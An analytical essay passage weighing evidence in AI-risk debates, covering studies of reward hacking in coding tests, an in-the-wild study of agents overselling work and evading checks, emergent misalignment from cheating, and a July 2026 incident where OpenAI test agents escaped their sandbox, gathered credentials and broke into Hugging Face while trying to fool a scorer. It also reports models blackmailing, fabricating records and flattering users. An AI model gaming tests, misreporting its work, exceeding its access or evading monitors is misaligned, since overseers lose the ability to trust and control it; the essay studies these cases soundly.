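A common reply to Bostrom's story about smiles was that a machine clever enough to paralyse everybody's face would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted this. Bostrom had already answered that it might know this and still not act on it. On the small scale of a programming test, o3 behaved as he said a machine could. This should have surprised people who expected a machine that understood what people wanted to behave well, so the evidence somewhat favours the worried side here.

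A milder explanation is that o3 treated the tasks as a kind of game that allows unusual solutions. On some tasks, after cheating, it reliably said that it had done what the user wanted. But people don't seem to treat METR's tasks as games. METR gives its human testers a financial incentive to score well, and it knows of only one who cheated the way the models do, though humans also have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

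METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)". o3 openly described how it cheated, and its programs usually failed in ways anyone running them would notice.

### What happens when people forbid it?

METR then tried asking o3 not to cheat, running each version of the instructions 20 times and counting how often the model's first reply contained a plan to cheat.

| What METR added to the instructions | Replies with a plan to cheat |
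|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat." | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack." | 70% |
| A statement that researchers would use the program to fight Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table shows that none of the requests came close to stopping o3, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the last two helped a little. A result of 70 per cent in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 48 and 85 per cent. This was also an unusually hard case, because METR had chosen the task on which o3 cheated every time.

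Someone with little experience of AI research has repeated part of the experiment. The author of *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer taking a short course in AI safety, ran the same task ten times, and o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference. But when the engineer added that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three runs out of ten. Even with so few runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop that large. (The engineer relied on another model to judge the runs, after trying it on a few examples.)

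Other experiments also suggest that the wording of instructions matters a lot. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic checks in existing programming problems to contradict the task descriptions. For instance, a description might imply that the right output is 2 while a check requires 3. A program that follows the description cannot pass every check, so a model that passes must have cheated. With the loosest of four sets of instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of one group of problems. With the strictest, which told models to stop and report any faulty check, it cheated on 1 per cent. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

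Strict instructions helped much less on larger problems that involve several files, where they cut GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let models end the task by asking for a human. GPT-5 then cheated 9 per cent of the time instead of 54, and o3 12 per cent instead of 49. The newest Claude model in the test improved much less.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) found less benefit from instructions. It gave seven AI agents artificial data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts, and the agents cheated in 57.1 per cent of runs. Instructions that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted answers they had recognised as invalid. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, the cheating rate measures how readily agents take an available shortcut, not how often they would find one in normal work.

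The prediction that people can't rely on a prohibition to stop a model from cheating has held up well, though a stronger prediction, that prohibitions would be useless, would have been wrong. The successful prediction is still only weak evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who expect developers to find and fix faults over time. Developers could do that even if a single sentence of instructions doesn't stop the cheating.

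### Do more capable models cheat more?

Amodei and his co-authors expected reward hacking to become more common as systems grew more complex. If developers steadily fixed it, it should instead become rarer. The two sides could therefore have made different forecasts on this question, but studies comparing weaker and stronger models contradict each other.

On ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more. GPT-5 did best on the unaltered problems, and it cheated on 76 per cent of one altered set. The exception was Anthropic's Claude models, where the newer ones cheated less than an older one. (Carlini works for Anthropic.)

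An audit by the company Cursor found nearly the reverse pattern among developers. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 copied a published fix in 63 per cent of its successes on a benchmark made from old software bugs. When Cursor cut off most internet access and hid each project's later history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. OpenAI's GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models, and their losses did not rise as steeply from older to newer models.

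Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, came to the opposite conclusion. They gave agents 30 large programming jobs, with visible checks that tested each feature separately and hidden checks that tested features in combination. Nearly every model passed the visible checks. The researchers measured reward hacking by how much worse a model did on the hidden checks, and this gap was smaller for stronger models.

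These studies disagree partly because they count different things. A weak programmer who tries honestly can get each feature to work but fail to make them work together, and SpecBench would record that as reward hacking. SpecBench also caught some blatant cases, such as a supposed compiler that consisted of 2,900 lines of memorised test answers. To be counted as cheating in Cursor's audit, a model had to be resourceful enough to find the published fix, but sensible programmers often look up known fixes. Jain says that doing so would be a legitimate part of the task for some tests. On ImpossibleBench, a weak model might have a low cheating rate only because it couldn't work out how to cheat.

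Cursor has a stake in these results because it sells coding tools, develops a model that competes with Claude and GPT, and prefers benchmarks built from private code, including one of its own. However, Jain reports that Cursor's model lost 20.7 points under the stricter conditions, more than any other model on that benchmark. Cursor had little reason to invent that result. MIRI's survey calls the evidence on capability mixed, although a clear rise would have suited MIRI better.

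Part of the apparent effect of capability may come from training by reward, which developers have used more heavily in recent models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that began as the same model and then went through different later training. The one trained mainly by reward cheated in 13.9 per cent of cases, and the other in 0.6 per cent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so training by reward may not explain the whole gap. But Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in four pairs of models. In each pair, the model with more training by reward cheated 32 to 170 per cent more often.

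The tests also covered tasks other than programming. In one, a model answered customers and had to send each of them a link for rating its service, and the test measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, a model sorted a user's email and could hide a message that recommended replacing it with a better assistant. Every model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Training by reward raised cheating by about 300 per cent on average in programming, compared with 43 per cent elsewhere, as one would expect if models learn to cheat from their programming exercises. These results support the account of how reward hacking arises, which began with the boat example, more than they support any claim about capability.

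Task difficulty seems to affect cheating more consistently than model capability does. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. On SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. GPT-5 cheated far more on ImpossibleBench's multi-file problems than on its short ones. People give more capable models harder work, so cheating could stay common even if each new model cheated less than the last on any given task.

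Developers can reduce reward hacking, though. In Thaman's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, and closing some obvious loopholes cut cheating by almost 88 per cent without making models less successful. Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite both results. But METR found, in a result Rogero quotes, that the later Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at some early versions of long programming tasks.

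### Cheating in ordinary work

The examples so far all come from tests, several of which researchers had designed to tempt the models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own programming. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce. The study looked for *overselling*, in which the agent gives the user a materially better impression of its work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, in which it weakens a check on its work without permission.

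In one session, an agent was supposed to ask a user sixteen questions about a project and write down the user's decisions. Its question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up a choice for each question and saved the list as a record of what the user had decided. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

| | Monitor evasion | Overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat sessions, severe cases | 1.9% | 1.8% |
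| SWE-chat sessions, all cases | 14.7% | 34.7% |
| Transluce's own sessions, severe cases | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own sessions, all cases | 0.7% | 5.7% |

"Severe" meant the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions by written rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict. People checked some of the disagreements.

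The severe cases came disproportionately from a few users. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, perhaps because that user had set many explicit rules for an agent to break. Given this concentration and the near-zero rates at Transluce, 2 per cent can't be treated as a general rate for AI agents. The finding is still good evidence that the misconduct occurs outside tests, which was reasonable to doubt when most published examples came from evaluations.

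It is less clear whether all of this is reward hacking, because nobody was rewarding these agents for high scores. Models get no reward for high scores in METR's tests either, and METR infers that they learned to cheat during training and kept doing so. That could also explain why an agent claims to have run tests it never ran. But Transluce found that agents that disabled checks often seemed overeager, reasoning that a small change didn't need the full procedure. Marcus would have expected unreliable models to make many false reports of success, without any theory of reward hacking, so the results give the worried side little advantage over him.

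### Can cheating lead to sabotage?

If reward hacking stayed within programming tests, it would be a minor fault, like the one in Thorstad's green tea example. The claim that learning to cheat could make a model behave badly in general is much bolder.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reward on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. Rogero, writing for MIRI, says that learning to cheat "drastically increased" other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Thaman, an independent researcher, says more cautiously that the wider misconduct can appear in some evaluations.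 Both summaries are compatible with the study, but a novice who read only Rogero's would probably picture the misconduct as more uniform.

Anthropic then trained the model further on human ratings, a standard way to improve a model's conduct. According to Rogero, this removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only by chatting with it could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

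This is probably the most favourable result for the worried side, since people who see AI faults as separate, minor defects had no reason to expect one to cause others. However, the researchers made sure that the model knew how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development. The early warnings also didn't predict the result. Amodei and his co-authors worried that a robot might block its own vision, but not that it would go on to sabotage its owner's work. By late 2025 the result was less surprising, because earlier that year other researchers had trained models on insecure code or harmless kinds of cheating and seen them misbehave on unrelated questions.

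MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats, but much less of the wider misconduct follows. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is still doing as it was told, so the training doesn't teach it to disobey. Rogero says that researchers don't yet understand well why the method works, that others have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends combining it with other safeguards. Still, researchers found both a serious fault and a partial remedy in the same experimental study, which is roughly how Barnett and colleagues expect AI development to go.

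Another remedy is to have a second model watch for cheating and to penalise whatever it catches. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the second model can't detect, and says OpenAI has found that such training can make models cheat in less obvious ways. If cheating rates fall over the next few years, a novice would therefore need to know how developers lowered them. The fall would support the unworried side if developers had closed the loopholes, but it would be much weaker evidence if they had trained models against the same detector that measures the rate.

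## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face confirm?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which made this a case of reward hacking, on a far larger scale than anything METR had seen in o3 a year earlier. People on every side of the dispute took the attack as evidence for what they already thought.

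### From an impossible task to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack software. Each task names one weakness in a program, and the agent has to exploit it to reach a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. Some of the tasks probably have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

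From July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The next day, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that other agents could reach, and they began to answer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by July 13.

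Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet, and on July 11 the agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

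The agents were trying to get around a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks with the codes they already had.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

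Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, and the rest had run on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The investigators say they can't rule out that Sol misled them.

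### Stealing answers or studying the scorer?

In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Hugging Face had similarly concluded that the agent was trying to cheat and had inferred that the company might hold the reference solutions, as quoted in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

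Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and sorted the reasons each had written down, allowing for several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
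| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model classified about 60 of the agents as focused mainly on the scorer and about 30 as focused mainly on solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. The first account was therefore more incomplete than false. OpenAI's August report, published on the same day as the investigators' report, still describes looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident.

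OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that the agents broke in, but the agents' motive is much harder to establish. A 2025 forecast that AI agents would hack a company to steal test answers would have looked perfect in July 2026 and only partly right by the end of August. A forecast that agents would break into a company's systems without permission would have remained correct throughout.

### Bad agents or a bad test?

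Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, discussed the attack in *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late July. He calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers did not intend. He recalls that critics had thought language models made the old fears about AI obsolete. They believed that a model trained to imitate human writing has no goals of its own, so it will behave well if its developers have it imitate a helpful assistant.

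*AI 2027* had replied in 2025 that this safety was temporary. It predicted that companies would add training that rewards finished tasks to make agents useful, and that this training would give the agents goals based on success. The agents would try to complete the current task, repeat the kinds of action that had earned rewards, and gain abilities that help with tasks in general.

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, sees the attack as much less ominous. According to the blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, Bradley argues that the agents cheated at their assigned task but showed no instrumental convergence, since they didn't try to protect themselves or their goals and didn't resist when people contained them. ndurner summarizes this view by calling the agents "means-misaligned" and not "ends-misaligned". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University similarly told Nolan (2026),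 in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models never departed from the goal OpenAI had set.

Bradley also expects developers to patch each new kind of cheating, arguing that they have already solved the smaller versions that appeared in coding tests. "Solved" is too strong, because GPT-5.6 Sol was still cheating on some of METR's tasks in June 2026.

The mathematician Ann Dooms blames the people who built the system. In a commentary for VUB, her university in Brussels, she writes that the agents learned by trial and error from a score that didn't register undesirable actions, and that their closed environment had holes. She sees no malicious intent in any of this. She also complains that talk of rebellious machines shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration.

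These readings are more compatible than they sound. Alexander accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, and says misalignment was always going to work like that. Dooms's faulty score is the imperfect measure in step 2 of the argument for catastrophe. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the main attacking model and found that agents had probed for hidden files and scoring code increasingly often, and that training had reinforced this. Alexander, Bradley and Dooms would all have expected that finding, so it hardly favours one over another. But it counts against the critics who thought that imitating a helpful assistant would keep a model well behaved.

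### What would have told the readings apart?

Bradley's best evidence is that no agent resisted being switched off, but the agents had little chance to resist. Early on July 12, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs without warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10 per cent chance of any agent learning in advance that it was about to be shut down. A warned agent would have had an 80 per cent chance of resisting on the worried view and a 5 per cent chance on Bradley's. The chance of seeing no resistance was then 92 per cent on the worried view and 99.5 per cent on Bradley's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.08 in his favour. If an agent had definitely been warned and had not resisted, the ratio would have been 4.75.

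When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen login details, some of the remaining agents simply noted that the details had stopped working and said they would wait, which is slightly better evidence for Bradley.

Some agents ended their own runs on purpose to learn something about the scorer that would help the others. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will protect itself only where surviving serves its goal. Several of these agents had reasoned that their own tasks were already lost.

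The evidence on whether the agents sought power is less favourable to Bradley. OpenAI found that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login details that might be useful to the whole group. Two thirds of the agents in the table had a similar interest. ndurner's July summary, that the models showed none of the behaviour instrumental convergence describes, is therefore out of date. The finding also fits the boldest claim in *AI 2027*, that agents would want to gain abilities in general, which Alexander had repeated a month before the August reports came out. Still, the agents wanted the access mostly to beat one test. The evidence would have been much stronger if an agent had gathered computing power or money for purposes unrelated to ExploitGym.

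Wijk and colleagues found that the test's instructions clearly limited each agent to one weakness in one program, so bad wording doesn't explain the attack. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So the agents understood what people wanted, as o3 did when METR questioned it. This doesn't refute Dooms, because a faulty score can also teach a model to ignore rules it understands.

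Ó hÉigeartaigh said in July that the models had shown no sign of scheming or trying to mislead their users. That claim now needs qualifying, because at least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain entries that agents faked as small trials. They did this to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, though they warn that their search could have missed stronger cases. They also found no agent that alerted a human to what was happening, and only three to six that considered it.

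One result supports both Bradley and Dooms. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. If ordinary safeguards have such a large effect, the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, and developers have something practical to fix. But OpenAI made this measurement itself, and only after the attack.

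### What surprised a worried investigator

In a 2022 essay, part of which appears on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra imagined an AI that tampers with its own feedback so that a user's thumbs-down is recorded as a thumbs-up. She was unsure whether an AI would do this in a laboratory and called it more speculative than subtler kinds of manipulation. In July 2026, agents tried something close to this in a company's own tests, so she had the general idea right.

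Even so, after the investigation she listed five things that she had been very wrong about when it began:

- **Scale.** She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that a single agent had started several others.
- **Communication.** She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled.
- **Motive.** She had believed that the agents wanted the answer keys.
- **Sacrifice.** She hadn't expected agents to give up their own chances to help the group.
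- **Tampering.** She hadn't known how hard the agents had tried to alter their own records.

These were mistaken beliefs about an event that had already happened, so they aren't failed forecasts in the usual sense. But they do show how little she could infer about the particulars from her general view. Someone who says that the worried side predicted the attack has to mean that it predicted something broad, such as that agents trained to succeed would break rules to do so.

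Surprise at the attack doesn't necessarily count against Cotra's framework, because the attack may have been even less likely under the rival framework. Neither side had written down beforehand how likely it thought such an attack was.

### Which steps of the argument gained support?

The attack clearly supports the first step, that AI systems will become very capable. Agents worked on a joint project for days and found software flaws that nobody had reported. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that earlier OpenAI models had run into the same barrier and given up. The attack also supports the claim, which few people denied, that imperfect measures lead to unwanted behaviour.

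The attack gives more limited support to the third step, that systems acquire goals their makers did not intend. Hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted goal, but nearly all were copies of one model taking one test, and they influenced each other, so they should count as closer to one observation than to 700.

Similar cases elsewhere provide a little more evidence. IST describes one from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software project into accepting malicious code, and a human refused. Most of the unauthorised actions in those tests came from an Anthropic model. But all the cases IST discusses involved hacking tests with some safety filters switched off, no live monitoring and a route to the internet. IST concludes that the agents seemed to be driven by the task at hand, not by any broader goal.

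Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, warned people worried about AI risk in July against claiming too much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander quotes Shlegeris's suspicion that OpenAI had given some of the models no training in good conduct. If so, the attack couldn't be evidence that such training fails. The August investigation did not settle whether he was right, because OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the main model.

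On the fourth step, the agents gained access to a real company's systems without permission. That supports the claim that AI agents will sometimes seek power. It doesn't show whether any would seek enough power to disempower humanity, or whether they would resist correction.

The evidence suggests that control failed as much because of OpenAI's decisions as because of its agents. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a security incident in July didn't know what that meant. The company also had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the controls would have worked, though a worried reader could answer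 that one of the leading developers hadn't switched them on.

The attack provides no direct evidence about the last step, a permanent loss of control. According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen found it somewhat reassuring that the incident wasn't worse. Alexander compares this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who takes comfort because the first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison assumes that AI incidents will get worse, which is what the two sides dispute. Doctors know from many earlier patients that cancer tends to get worse, but nobody has seen how a series of AI incidents ends. The limited harm is weak evidence for Cowen's side, and it would be stronger if the agents had had both a reason and an opportunity to do more harm.

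Cotra draws a much darker conclusion. She wrote at the end of August that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. That forecast has a date, but it is about what agents could do, so it might come true without anybody seeing such an operation.

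## Do today's models have the alien goals that were predicted?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a goal that nobody at OpenAI had chosen, though the aim of beating one test explains most of what they did. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict stranger goals. They expect training to leave AI systems with a tangle of odd drives that would produce good behaviour under ordinary conditions but could lead a much more powerful system to outcomes nobody wanted.

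*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, a page on the book's website, illustrates this with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, so training would reward them all equally. They would lead to different behaviour only when the AI had other options.

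Yudkowsky and Soares support the prediction with an analogy to evolution. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct, they write in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, and probably don't know that this will feed them in winter. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar, which led them to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, yet most people use contraception happily and few rush to donate sperm or eggs. In an informal online poll, about 49 per cent of more than 1,500 people said they wouldn't pay a dollar for a million children to carry one of their chromosomes. Genetically, that is like having nearly 22,000 children. (Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously.)

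Barnett and colleagues think evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. Natural selection can change only genes, which don't contain what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every parameter of the model. They think training is more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to the work of animal breeders, who choose the traits they want. But upbringing can fail too. S.K., a forum commenter who answered Barnett and colleagues' essay passage by passage, points out that people brought up to condemn extramarital sex still have it.

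Squirrels also have no concept of winter, but language models have learned from many descriptions of kindness and helpfulness, so training could perhaps tie their behaviour directly to those concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the training data are ambiguous, because "do what helps people" and "do what makes people say you helped" would earn the same ratings.

How testable these predictions are depends on their wording. A page on the book's website, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, describes an AI's preferences as "at least slightly different from what any human intended", which almost everyone in the dispute would accept. The book itself makes a much stronger claim, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", but that claim concerns systems that don't exist yet.

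### Did MIRI expect machines to misunderstand us?

Today's models mostly do what people ask, and usually what people meant even when the request was badly worded. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI more optimistic. He separates the problem of specifying what people value in a form a machine can use from the problem of getting the machine to pursue it. Barnett thinks MIRI expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. He didn't claim that GPT-4 had the goal of bringing about good outcomes.

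The most disputed early text is Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that makes any outcome you specify more likely. It can't take instructions in English, so you set it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

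Many readers took this as a warning that machines would misunderstand what we ask for. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note denying that he had ever thought a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. He says the device in the story isn't an AI, and that the story shows how much information a machine's *own values* would have to contain.

Barnett quotes other texts that are harder to explain away. Soares wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about.

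MIRI can also point to texts that support its reply. Its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes too, warned that it wouldn't be enough for a system to be "smart enough to figure out the intended goals". Developers would also have to make it pursue them. Rob Bensinger, another member of MIRI, had published an essay in 2013 called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". (Barnett objects that Bensinger's genie does care about the goal its programmers wrote down, and ignores only what they meant by it.)

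Readers can check these quotations, which partly support each side. MIRI did write in its 2017 agenda, years before ChatGPT, that understanding wouldn't be enough. But it also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. Bensinger has also conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a comment that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, which now looks badly wrong.

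The failed prediction matters less if specifying values was always the smaller problem, as Soares says he had long believed. It would be easy to write a program that asks GPT-4 what is good, or one that telephones a sensible stranger, but neither would make a powerful system act on the answer. The comparison isn't quite fair to Barnett, though. Unlike the stranger's good sense, a model's understanding is part of the system that developers are training, so they may be able to build on it.

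In a later, simpler version of his point, Barnett recalls that around 2015 many people who worried about AI expected it to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally. He says language models typically don't treat instructions that way. He is right about ordinary requests, and people who worry about AI should count this as evidence against the older picture. The failures in METR's tests and at Hugging Face fit Bensinger's title better, because the models could say what people wanted but did something else.

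### Six cases of bad behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that current AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that a truly kind AI and one with alien drives would both behave well in typical conditions, so people have to look at unusual conditions to tell the two apart. They list six cases that they say fit "alien drives" and contradict the view that it is easy to make AIs nice.

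Barnett and colleagues answer that all six kinds of behaviour are "distinctly human, not alien". They explain this only for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. Human counterparts for the others are easy to find.

| System | What it did | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 | Lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware in tests | Fraudsters |
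| Nine of ten models in an invented scenario | Chose to let a person die, or acted out that choice, to avoid an update | People who kill to save themselves |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Faked results on coding tasks, apologised, then cheated again where it was harder to spot | Students who cheat |
| Grok | Made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Nazis |
| ChatGPT | Flattered its users excessively after an update | Courtiers |
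| Several chatbots | Encouraged users' delusions | Cult leaders |

Some of these cases are weaker evidence than the list suggests. The instructions given to the early Opus 4 invited scheming, and Anthropic believed that the released version behaved roughly like other models. (Extreme actions were rare in that version, but still more common than in earlier Claude models.)

Anthropic also designed the second scenario, in which the models could cancel a call to the emergency services. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's warning that its prompts may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, because they put so many important details together that the model may have inferred that it was meant to use them. However, in a related scenario Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it had reasoned that the situation was real. Willison (2026) also quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment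 team, who said the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". Anthropic had therefore not set out to sample typical behaviour, though this doesn't make the results false.

Instructions also played a part outside the laboratory. One example listed under delusions is a cult that formed around a chatbot. According to the notes to the list, someone had told the bot to blur the line between reality and fiction. S.K. says Grok had allegedly been told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. S.K. thinks this makes the case worse, since nobody at xAI was trying to produce a Nazi.

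Barnett and colleagues also stress that such behaviour is rare. To use invented numbers, if people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day and one in 100,000 went badly wrong, journalists would have 1,000 shocking stories a day to report, so six stories are very weak evidence of the rate. But rarity doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect trouble mainly in unusual conditions.

### What would "alien" rule out?

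The labels "human" and "alien" can both be stretched to fit almost any misconduct by an AI. People have lied, cheated, killed, flattered and founded cults, so if "human" means only that some person has done it, the label rules out almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same problem with "alien". They say that nobody can guess which drives a model has, so any lapse from good behaviour can count as a sign of alien drives.

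The prediction that models will have alien goals rules out a model that does what its developers intended even in strange and stressful situations. If new models kept passing tests of this, and the testers had good reason to think the models weren't just recognising the tests, we should become less confident that models have alien drives.

"Human" would rule out conduct that makes sense for no person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several candidates:

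- Conversations between two models can drift into bizarre gibberish.
- GPT-5 sometimes writes terrible prose that other models rate as delightful.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players of the game *Minecraft* into a small box to "protect" them.

S.K. adds a GPT-4o persona that was obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about them. These examples are much harder to call "human" than the original six. Still, most are quirks and don't show that a model has a goal it would pursue no matter what. ChatGPT's fondness for goblins was just as odd, and OpenAI traced it to a faulty scoring program.

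Comparing models with humans on a single act may also be a mistake. A human flatterer usually wants something, such as a promotion, and stops when there is nothing to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ChatGPT has something closer to a bare impulse to flatter, which continues even when the user is losing touch with reality. They note that the same models readily agree in the abstract that feeding a delusion is harmful. This supports their claim that knowing what is good doesn't guarantee good conduct. But they admit that a model might lose track of that knowledge six hours into a conversation, which would be a failure of competence rather than a sign of alien goals.

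Even a clear answer about whether today's models have alien goals would settle less about their danger than either side suggests. Barnett and colleagues argue that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that human drives have also produced genocide. An alien mind could also be harmless. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would make, such as calling a gorilla a school bus, but nobody concludes from this that they would seize power.

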